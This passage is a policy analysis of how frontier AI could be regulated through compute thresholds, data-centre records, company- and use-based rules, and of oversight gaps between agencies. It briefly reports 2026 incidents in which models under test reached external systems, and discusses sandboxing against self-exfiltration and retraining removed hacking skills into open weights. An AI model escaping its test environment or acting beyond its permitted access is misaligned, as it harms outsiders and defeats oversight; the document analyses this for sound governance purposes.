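Further training after pre-training can also add a great deal to a model's capabilities. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem before answering. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards the successful attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a much smaller model, o3-mini, matched o1 in mathematics and coding only months later. Epoch AI thinks training o3-mini probably took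 less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning makes facility records harder to interpret. Pre-training once took about 99% of a model's training computation, but by mid-2025 industry observers estimated that later stages, including reinforcement learning, took 10 to 20%. During those stages, the chips spend much of their time generating answers. To someone monitoring only power and network traffic, this may look more like serving customers than training a model.

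Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that need answers under any threshold. If a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it, do the lost operations count? If a model keeps learning after release, when does training end? If a developer uses a large, regulated model to invent a more efficient design, should the large model's regulatory requirements also apply to a small model built on that design? Legislators can answer each question, but two states that set identical thresholds could answer differently.

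Finally, a user can get more from a finished model by spending more computation when it runs. The model can reason for longer or make many attempts. Suppose that it finds a working attack 5% of the time and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This works best when the user can easily check which attempt succeeded, as a hacker usually can. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might in this way manage a task that would otherwise require one trained with 10²⁶, though these figures are illustrative. None of the threshold laws the paper compares imposes any duty concerning the computation used to run a model.

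### A change no power meter records

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far a dangerous ability can shift without leaving a trace in a data centre. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate but left the score far above its predecessor's 33%.

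The usual formula for training computation helps to explain why facility records would miss this. Mertens and colleagues use it in their study:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. Chip-hours put an upper limit on *C*, but they don't reveal how the developer divided it between *N* and *D*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model with a trillion weights from about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion weights from about 83 trillion.

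The formula also doesn't depend on what the text is about. A chip uses about as much electricity to process a page about breaking into a web browser as one about French grammar. Moonshot could have replaced every page it removed with a harmless one and received the same electricity bill. To detect the change, an official would have to read the training data, which belongs to the developer, or test the model.

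Facility records would be just as unhelpful if someone reversed the change. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) dates the public release of the weights to November 4. Anyone with the weights can now try to train the missing material back in. This would probably take a tiny fraction of the original computation, on a cluster too small to interest any of the regulators in the table.

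### What a data centre can show that a test cannot

If a company trains a frontier model for its own researchers and never announces it, CAISI has nothing to test. The cluster used to train the model still needs chips, electricity and cooling, and someone outside the company usually supplies at least one of them.

Regulators now rely on developers to declare their own models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU AI Act nor Biden's executive order created an independent technical way to check whether developers had reported their computation accurately or disclosed every relevant run. Facility records could provide part of that check.

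Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that its new model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Its cloud provider's records show ten million H100-hours during the months of training. At 40% of top speed, that is

10⁷ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

well above the threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies devote a lot of their computation to experiments with different training recipes, and some of the chips may have been serving customers. The records would not prove that the developer had lied, but they would justify asking what else it had been running.

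The same records are better at ruling out large training runs. One million H100-hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations even at full speed, so nobody could have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP with them. If a company's records are complete and come to a total that low, an evaluator can spend its time elsewhere. But the records may be incomplete, since a company may rent chips from several providers or own some itself.

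Facility records can also help show the scale at which a company runs a model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

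Most evaluations, including CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, can help an official judge what one agent might do in an afternoon, but they are a poor guide to what 10,000 agents might do together in four days. An evaluator could run a larger test, but not often on a budget like CAISI's.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 agents each kept one H100 busy for 88 hours. The chips would draw 12 to 16 megawatts and, at 40% of top speed, perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1% of a 10²⁶-operation training run. Actual use could be far higher or lower. On these assumptions, the data-centre operator would see a large customer using chips steadily for about four days, which is unremarkable at a big site, but could not tell whether the agents were studying fluids or looking for weaknesses in a power grid.

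Counting chips can also understate how quickly this kind of use is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of hardware could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, an increase that even a complete register of chips would not have shown.

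The systems through which people use models can provide more detailed evidence. Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models as they run, and finds that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a government-backed operator determined to evade it. These methods also raise greater privacy concerns than training records, because an official who monitors individual requests may learn what people asked. For most purposes, counting active chips is less intrusive but provides much less information.

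### Regulating the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that lawmakers start by regulating the companies that develop frontier AI, rather than data centres or models. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

The law would apply to a company that, for example, spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. It would cover the company's activities as a whole, so it could address matters that aren't properties of any one model, such as how the company protects secret training methods or whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. American regulators treat banks and insurers in a similar way, because these firms' products change too quickly for a separate law on each.

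Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on rough proxies, and that nobody has found a better technical trigger for models than training computation. But they object that this proxy gets worse as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contribute more to capability. A company can also adjust a run to finish just below a threshold, but it would find it much harder to hide that it is a frontier developer. They estimate that only five to ten American firms qualify as frontier developers.

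Outsiders can see spending relatively easily. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. If outsiders can produce such estimates, a regulator with the power to demand accounts should have little trouble deciding which companies to cover.

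This approach deals well with undeclared models. A covered company would have duties from the start of its research, whether or not it planned to release anything, and a regulator would not have to prove that a particular run had exceeded a threshold. The approach would also avoid arguments about whether a restarted run counts twice.

A law that applies only to companies above a spending threshold is less effective for small companies and foreign ones. The efficiency gaps that Mertens and colleagues found suggest that, at least below the frontier, a skilled developer with a modest budget could produce a model as capable as a much larger company's. The threshold would miss that developer. Z.ai and Moonshot publish model weights that Americans can download, but an American law on large companies would give officials little control over how either firm trains its models.

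Regulators would still need both kinds of evidence under a company-based law. They would have to check a company's claims about its computation against records and test its models to find out whether its safety procedures worked. The proposal changes who has legal duties more than it changes what regulators need to know. Lawmakers can also combine it with a compute threshold, as the House draft does by adding a revenue limit.

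### Regulating the use

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would focus governance on what people use a model for. They compare a large pickup truck driven slowly by careful adults with small cars that are less powerful but more dangerous, because inexperienced teenagers drive them at 90 miles an hour. Similarly, a small model that gives bad advice in a clinic may do more harm than a huge one that never leaves a laboratory.

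One proposal is for developers to disclose where their training data came from, how old the data are and which uses they suit. Either the industry or CAISI could then rate models for particular purposes, much as the video-game industry gives games age ratings. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer trains a model mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. A clinic in rural sub-Saharan Africa that used the model to analyse patients' records might get unreliable answers, however much computation had gone into training it.

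Kimi K3.1 Pro supports Frazier and Reddie's emphasis on data, since Moonshot changed the model's capabilities by changing its training data. They are also right that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP does nothing about bias, unreliable advice and many other everyday harms, because the size of the training run has almost no bearing on them.

Their approach is less convincing for the risks that CAISI and UK AISI test. A regulator can learn from a hospital how it plans to use a model, but not from someone planning to attack the hospital. General-purpose models also have too many possible uses for anyone to rate them all before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can be costly for the ordinary businesses that must comply, and may discourage them from adopting AI.

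Frazier and Reddie would keep compute thresholds only as a reason to look more closely at a model's training data and intended uses. A health regulator could then set rules for using models in clinics without data-centre records, but officials looking for an undeclared frontier model would still need those records.

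## Where responsibilities fall between bodies

Data-centre records and test results are useful only if some official has the job of acting on them. Defenders of separate regulators expect governments to assign these jobs clearly, or to fill any gap with an agreement between agencies. Supporters of a single office expect two agencies to leave awkward matters to each other, as the FDA and Massachusetts did with the compounding pharmacy. Each side can be right about different matters, so the legal texts have to be checked for each one.

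### Why nobody acts when several bodies could

The American legal scholar William Buzbee offered an influential explanation of such gaps in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). In the tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each keeps the profit from an extra animal but shares the damage with everyone else. Buzbee applies the same reasoning to regulators that share authority over a problem, except that they leave the authority unused. An agency that takes on a new problem has to pay for staff and antagonize the industry, and it may get little of the credit. If it holds back, it can blame the other agencies when something goes wrong. Citizens don't know which agency to lobby, so no agency feels much pressure to act. One of Buzbee's examples is urban sprawl. Towns, states and federal agencies all influence it through zoning, roads and taxes, but none of them is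 responsible for controlling it.

Game theorists study a similar situation called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* agencies can each solve a problem at cost *c*, and all of them gain *b* if any one does, where *b* is larger than *c*. A lone agency would always act. When there are several, each is tempted to wait. In equilibrium an agency does equally well by acting, which yields *b* − *c*, or by waiting, which yields *b* unless all the others wait too. If *q* is the chance that an agency waits, then

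b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b,

and the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of what it gains, the problem goes unsolved 4% of the time with two agencies and about 13% of the time with five. Real agencies can talk to each other, which should lower these figures. They also care about blame, which the calculation leaves out and Buzbee considers important.

A body that tries to fill a gap may lack the power to do so. Foster and Swiney (2021), in *A Biotechnology "Regulatory Commons" Problem*, apply Buzbee's idea to three Hawaiian counties that passed ordinances on genetically modified crops and pesticides. A federal appeals court struck the ordinances down in 2016, mainly because state law preempted them. American states could likewise lack the power to regulate AI model development if Congress adopts the House draft's three-year bar on state laws about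 it.

Freeman and Rossi start with agencies that do act but interfere with each other. Two agencies may do the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in antitrust. They may also do similar jobs in different areas. The FDA regulates most American food, while the Agriculture Department regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs. Agencies with different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as park managers and border police do along the border. Several agencies may each have to approve the same project, such as a power line across federal land.

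Model evaluation and facility regulation most resemble the work of agencies at the border, because CAISI and BIS have different missions but sometimes need each other's information. Congress hasn't told them to cooperate, which is common according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. The paper cites a count by Farhang and Yaver in which the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and adds that agencies start most of their joint policymaking voluntarily.

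The two accounts seem to give opposite advice about adding a second agency. Freeman and Rossi count it as insurance in case the first one fails, while Buzbee describes agencies that use each other as an excuse not to act. A second agency works as insurance if the law requires it to act whether or not the first one has, but if the law merely allows it to act, it can wait for the other agency to do so.

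### A test for whether a matter is covered

A matter is covered only if some body has the duty and the power to deal with it, the information to notice it and the skill to judge it. Two or more bodies may also cover it together if a written arrangement sets out what each does and when one must contact another.

Past accidents show that oversight can fail because one element is missing. Homeland Security lacked information about the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and neither regulator of the compounding pharmacy had a clear duty to act. In AI evaluation, CAISI lacks the power to demand access to a closed model.

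### Model weights in a rented building

If an AI company from Ohio rents a data centre near Frankfurt to train its next model, which it plans to sell in Europe, two sets of European rules apply to the data centre's physical security.

*Article 55* of the AI Act (activeMind.legal) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". This duty falls on the AI company even when someone else owns the building. Under *Recital 115* (European Commission), the protection should last for the model's whole life and could include securing weights and servers and controlling physical access.

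The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI, lists measures for protecting the weights of unreleased models. A company that signs the code keeps a register of every device and location where it stores these weights. It encrypts them, limits entry to the data centre to people who need it, and has the site inspected regularly for intruders and unknown devices. These commitments don't apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signing is optional. A company may meet the EU AI Act's requirements in another way.

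The other set of rules is the NIS2 Directive, which classes data-centre service providers as "essential entities", as the law firm Ashurst notes. *The NIS 2 Directive*, a private guide, describes the directive's "all-hazards" approach, which requires operators to prepare for physical disruption as well as cyberattacks. This duty falls on the owner of the Frankfurt building.

The AI Office may therefore assume that the authority responsible for NIS2 has checked the data centre's physical security. That authority may assume that the AI Office is overseeing the security of the model weights, if it knows the data centre holds them at all. Simmons & Simmons' *Europe's new cyber rules* explains that the EU and Britain are tightening these rules because an attack on a data centre can quickly spread to other sectors. The NIS2 authority has less reason to worry about the theft of weights, because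 secretly copying a model doesn't interrupt any service.

The AI Office has the oversight duty and much of the information, because a signatory must describe its security measures in a report and attach any outside review of them. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Office request documents, access the model and give orders to the provider, but it gives no express right to enter a data centre. The NIS2 authority can enter, and its inspectors know how to check a building, but nobody has to tell it which rooms hold a frontier model. That authority may not be German, because NIS2 generally places a data-centre company under the country where it has its main European establishment.

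For now, the developer's contract with the data-centre operator has to connect model evaluation with data-centre regulation. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025) observes that none of the Act's duties on AI providers and users is specific to data centres, but many affect data centres indirectly through their customers. A contract can give the AI company's own inspectors a right to visit, but it doesn't give that right to public officials.

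Inspecting a data centre would also miss some of the ways outsiders reach a model. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given to a contractor.

Britain and the United States have fewer laws to connect. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Ofcom would oversee the security of British data centres, but the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. No US federal regulator has a general duty to check how American data centres protect model weights.

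### A model that only its developer uses

A company can use a new model internally long before it releases it. Suppose the company finishes training in January, uses the model to write its own research code, and releases it in October. An evaluator may assume that it will see the model before release and that little can happen until then. The data-centre operator sees a busy cluster and has no reason to ask whether the company is training a model or using one.

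The EU text supports both readings. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which puts the emphasis on October. Under another recital, a model used for purely internal processes should not count as on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Whether a model that writes most of a company's code is "essential" to its products is debatable.

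The code is clearer that a signatory should not continue developing or using a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable, so the company would have to make that judgement while the model is still internal. The AI Office would normally see the reasoning much later, because the company's full report is due when the model goes on the market. That report can be up to 15 business days late if the company has submitted an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The full report must say how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. In this example, the AI Office would read about the nine months of internal use after they had ended.

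The regulator might learn something sooner from reports on the company's older models. A signatory must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and outline how it plans to develop them over the next six months. The two-week notice for models above the computation threshold could come even earlier, although a company could argue that the notice doesn't apply to a model it doesn't plan to sell.

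In the United States, California comes closest to covering internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law doesn't give the office power to test the models or stop their use, and the office doesn't specialize in testing frontier models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has that expertise but can't require developers to give it access. Federal law doesn't require either body to refer concerns to the other.

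### Training abroad or at several sites

Suppose an American company trains a model partly in Ohio and partly in a rented data centre in Malaysia. BIS would consider the export of the chips, but its November 2026 rule isn't aimed at American customers. Malaysian officials would approve the building and its power supply, and might reasonably leave the model to American officials. CAISI might assume BIS would notice a large training run by an American company abroad. Each data centre would record only its own share of the work.

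Whether reporting is organised by building or by company affects whether the records of a single run are kept together. Heim and colleagues treat a compute provider as a legal entity rather than a location, so a run spread over three of one provider's data centres would appear in a single set of records. S.5616 called for a report on each site. Neither method would combine the records of a run that used two unrelated providers in two countries.

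If the company sells the model in Europe, the AI Act's threshold applies to the total computation used in training, wherever it took place. The provider has to state the computing resources and training time in its technical documentation. Signatories to the code are also expected to describe any technique that makes training across several sites much more efficient or practical. The AI Office could learn from these descriptions that data-centre thresholds are about to become less useful.

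The developer has the best list of locations. Its register of the places where it stores unreleased weights should include both Ohio and Malaysia. The AI Office could ask to see the register, but it would be relying on the developer's own account. NIS2 wouldn't help much, because it applies to foreign companies only if they offer services in the EU, and a Malaysian data centre with one American tenant may not.

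If the company never offers the model in Europe, it does not even have to add up the computation. Because the American reporting rules have lapsed, no federal body has to collect the figures from either site.

### The place where testers run a model

In several incidents in 2026, AI models under test reached external systems that their testers had not meant them to touch. Evaluations can therefore put people outside the test at risk, and someone has to contain that risk.

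The developer may assume the evaluator has isolated its computers, while the evaluator may assume the developer or cloud provider has set up the network correctly. A data-centre operator sees internet traffic from a paying customer, and a national cybersecurity agency may first hear about the problem from a victim.

The European code deals with parts of this. Signatories must run their models in sandboxes, or closed computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. Outside evaluators must have suitable information-security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. When a test requires unusually deep access to a model, the developer must consider the added security risk to the model. These rules mostly keep models and commercial secrets from getting out, and include much less on protecting a hospital or a software company from a model that sends commands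 out during a test.

A rule meant to stop developers from training their models on test questions may also remove a safeguard. Unless an outside evaluator gives express permission, a developer can't store or analyse what the evaluator sends to the model or what the model returns. Without that permission, the developer also can't routinely monitor the test for signs that the model has left its sandbox. A sensible agreement would allow automatic alarms for outgoing attacks while keeping the questions secret.

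Reporting has a similar weak point. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the evaluator discovers the breach and doesn't tell the signatory, the five-day period doesn't start. The code requires signatories to make it easy for others to report incidents, but does not require evaluators to report them.

Most of these rules don't apply to government testers, because the code binds the companies that sign it. UK AISI changed its procedures after its incidents, and it has the control, information and skill to isolate a test. But it lacks a specific legal duty, checked by another body, to protect outsiders. Laws against hacking are a poor substitute because they usually depend on what a person knew or intended.

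### Energy counted by model and by building

Osborne Clarke notes that the AI Act has "surprisingly little to say about energy-efficiency and sustainability". It does require the provider of a general-purpose model to record the model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation and show this to the AI Office on request. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres instead report their total energy consumption each year.

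An official who has both numbers can't turn one into the other. If the Frankfurt site ran at 100 megawatts for a 36-day training run, it would use

100 × 24 × 36 = 86,400 megawatt-hours.

If the site ran at the same level all year, its annual report would show 876,000 megawatt-hours. The training run would account for about a tenth of that, and the rest might have gone to failed experiments, later models or customers' requests. Adding the two reports would count the training run's energy twice. If the company had trained the model in Ohio, the energy used for training would appear in the European file on the model but not in any European data-centre report.

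Neither the report to the AI Office nor the report to the data-centre database gives a separate figure for the electricity a popular model uses across all the buildings that serve it, which over the model's life may be more than its training used. The AI Office and the data-centre authority may each assume that the other has this figure. Few people will come to harm because of this gap, but a government couldn't use the two reports to tax or label models by their energy use.

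### True gaps, overlaps and weak enforcement

In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) study how Congress restructured banking regulation. They warn against treating every untidy division of work as the same fault, as reformers often do. Whether two agencies have overlapping authority is a separate question from whether they coordinate. Removing an overlap doesn't make the remaining agencies coordinate, and it may remove the insurance that Freeman and Rossi value.

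| Matter | What exists | What is missing | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a rented European data centre | Duties on the developer and the operator, and inspectors for the building | A link between the AI Office and the inspectors | Overlap, with weak coverage in practice |
| Internal use in the EU | A duty to assess risks, at least for models headed for the market | Timely information, and a clear rule for models that stay internal | Partial gap |
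| Internal use in the United States | CAISI's skill, and summaries sent to California | A federal duty and the power to obtain a model | True gap |
| Spread-out training of a model sold in Europe | A duty to declare the total computation | Independent checks at the sites | Covered in law, weak in practice |
| Spread-out training of an American company's model not sold in Europe | Separate records at each site | A body with the duty to combine them | True gap |
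| Isolation of tests | Control, information and skill, held by the evaluator | A duty to protect outsiders | True gap |
| Energy use | Two separate reports | A way to match models to buildings | Overlap, with a small gap for energy used in serving customers |

Closing most of the true gaps requires legislation, because two agencies can't agree to create a power that neither has. Officials can often resolve overlaps themselves. Fixing weak enforcement mainly takes staff and practice. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but enforcement powers have been in force for only four months, so it's too early to say that the European arrangements have failed.

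### Which remedies have worked elsewhere

A government could name a lead agency for each matter, which must act unless it formally passes the matter on. In Britain, a written agreement from 1997 divided responsibility for financial stability between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, but left unclear who would lead. When customers queued to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock in September 2007, the authority supervised the bank, the Bank of England could lend to it, and only the Treasury could guarantee the deposits. A parliamentary committee criticised the lack of clear leadership, and Parliament later abolished the authority and gave the Bank of England much more responsibility. The necessary powers and a written agreement were not enough, so a written arrangement passes the four-part test only if it also specifies who takes charge.

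Naming a lead agency doesn't ensure that the work is done well. Freeman and Rossi describe a 2009 agreement that gave the EPA the lead on Energy Star labels for appliances and the Energy Department the lead on a similar programme for buildings, with a joint board above both. In March 2010 the GAO reported that it had obtained Energy Star approval for 15 invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Its investigation had begun before the agreement, so this doesn't show that the agreement failed, but a clear division of labour did not protect against weak checks. A lead agency can also gain too much control, which is the Federation of American Scientists' complaint about the NSA director's role in classifying frontier models.

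The strongest version of this remedy is to merge the agencies, but the American evidence for it is poor. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies after September 11, 2001. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug-trafficking cases continued afterwards, and that the Government Accountability Office saw a risk of duplicate investigations and danger to officers. In a reply to their article, Biber (2012) expects the choice between combining and dividing decisions to be a permanent problem.

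Information-sharing powers would help most when a model is trained at several sites or its weights are kept in a rented building. The European Union's *NIS2* doesn't forbid such sharing, but it requires officials who exchange information to keep it confidential and protect companies' commercial interests. In May 2026, a group of European authorities adopted common templates for reporting incidents under NIS2. If these included a box for "unreleased AI model weights on site", an inspector would know when to call the AI Office, though only after an incident.

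Allowing officials to share information is weaker than requiring them to. In 2010 salmonella in eggs from two Iowa companies made almost 2,000 people ill. The FDA was responsible for the safety of whole eggs, while Agriculture Department staff graded eggs for quality at one of the companies. The graders had recorded dirty conditions but didn't alert the FDA. An AI rule should therefore specify which facts an official must pass on, and by when.

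Joint inspections suit the Frankfurt data centre, because the NIS2 authority could use its right of entry and bring a specialist who knows how attackers steal model weights. Britain uses a similar system for its most dangerous industrial sites, where the Health and Safety Executive and an environmental regulator act together as one authority. At the Buncefield oil depot, this system failed to catch a tank gauge that had been sticking for months. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from the tank and caused an explosion that injured more than 40 people. The two regulators then investigated and prosecuted the companies together, so neither could say that the site had been the other's responsibility.

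The easiest remedy is for agencies to agree on which of them will handle which cases, as American agencies often do. In 1954 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would bring a case over a given prescription-drug advertisement. They could divide the work this way because both already had the power to act. Freeman and Rossi warn that courts generally can't enforce such agreements, and that no single database lists them. They cite a count of 71 food-safety agreements among more than 15 federal agencies, yet the GAO still found poor coordination in that field.

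A hand-off is stronger if a law backs it. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a hydroelectric dam, it must follow certain other agencies' recommendations unless a recommendation conflicts with the law, and it must publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress could give CAISI's advice the same weight when BIS sets security conditions for exported chips.

A standard clause in every testing agreement could divide responsibility for keeping tests isolated. It would make the evaluator responsible for containment, let the developer run alarms, and require whichever party notices an escape to tell the other and the national cybersecurity agency within hours. CAISI and UK AISI could adopt the clause without new legislation, but only a law could bind everyone to it.

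The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, recommends wider use of agreements, consultation and jointly written rules. However, Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that requiring such methods by law can make it unclear who answers to the president for a decision. This is a reason to name the responsible official in the text of any arrangement.

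All these remedies depend on someone noticing the problem. The last one, a duty to report unassigned matters, would apply to any official who finds a risk that no body seems to cover. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to do something similar in finance. Its members include the heads of the main financial regulators, and it looks for risks that no single regulator covers. The council can close a gap by placing a large company that isn't a bank under stricter supervision, but keeping gaps closed required political support that didn't last. It placed four companies under this supervision, including the insurer AIG, which the government had rescued in 2008. A court overturned one of those decisions and the council withdrew the other three, leaving none by the end of 2018.

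A deadline to act or explain could make such reports harder to ignore. American chemicals law set up a committee of several agencies to recommend substances for testing, and required the EPA to start the process for a recommended substance within a year or publish its reasons for not doing so. When the EPA missed the deadline, environmental campaigners sued, and won in 1980. The deadline gave outsiders a specific requirement to enforce, which a general duty to coordinate does not.

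A modest AI version could have CAISI, BIS, CISA and the Energy Department each send the commerce secretary a yearly list of matters they had come across but could not assign. For each matter, the secretary would have to name a responsible body, ask Congress for the missing power, or explain publicly why no action was needed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Internal use of frontier models would probably be on the first list, and would stay there until Congress gave someone the right to examine them.
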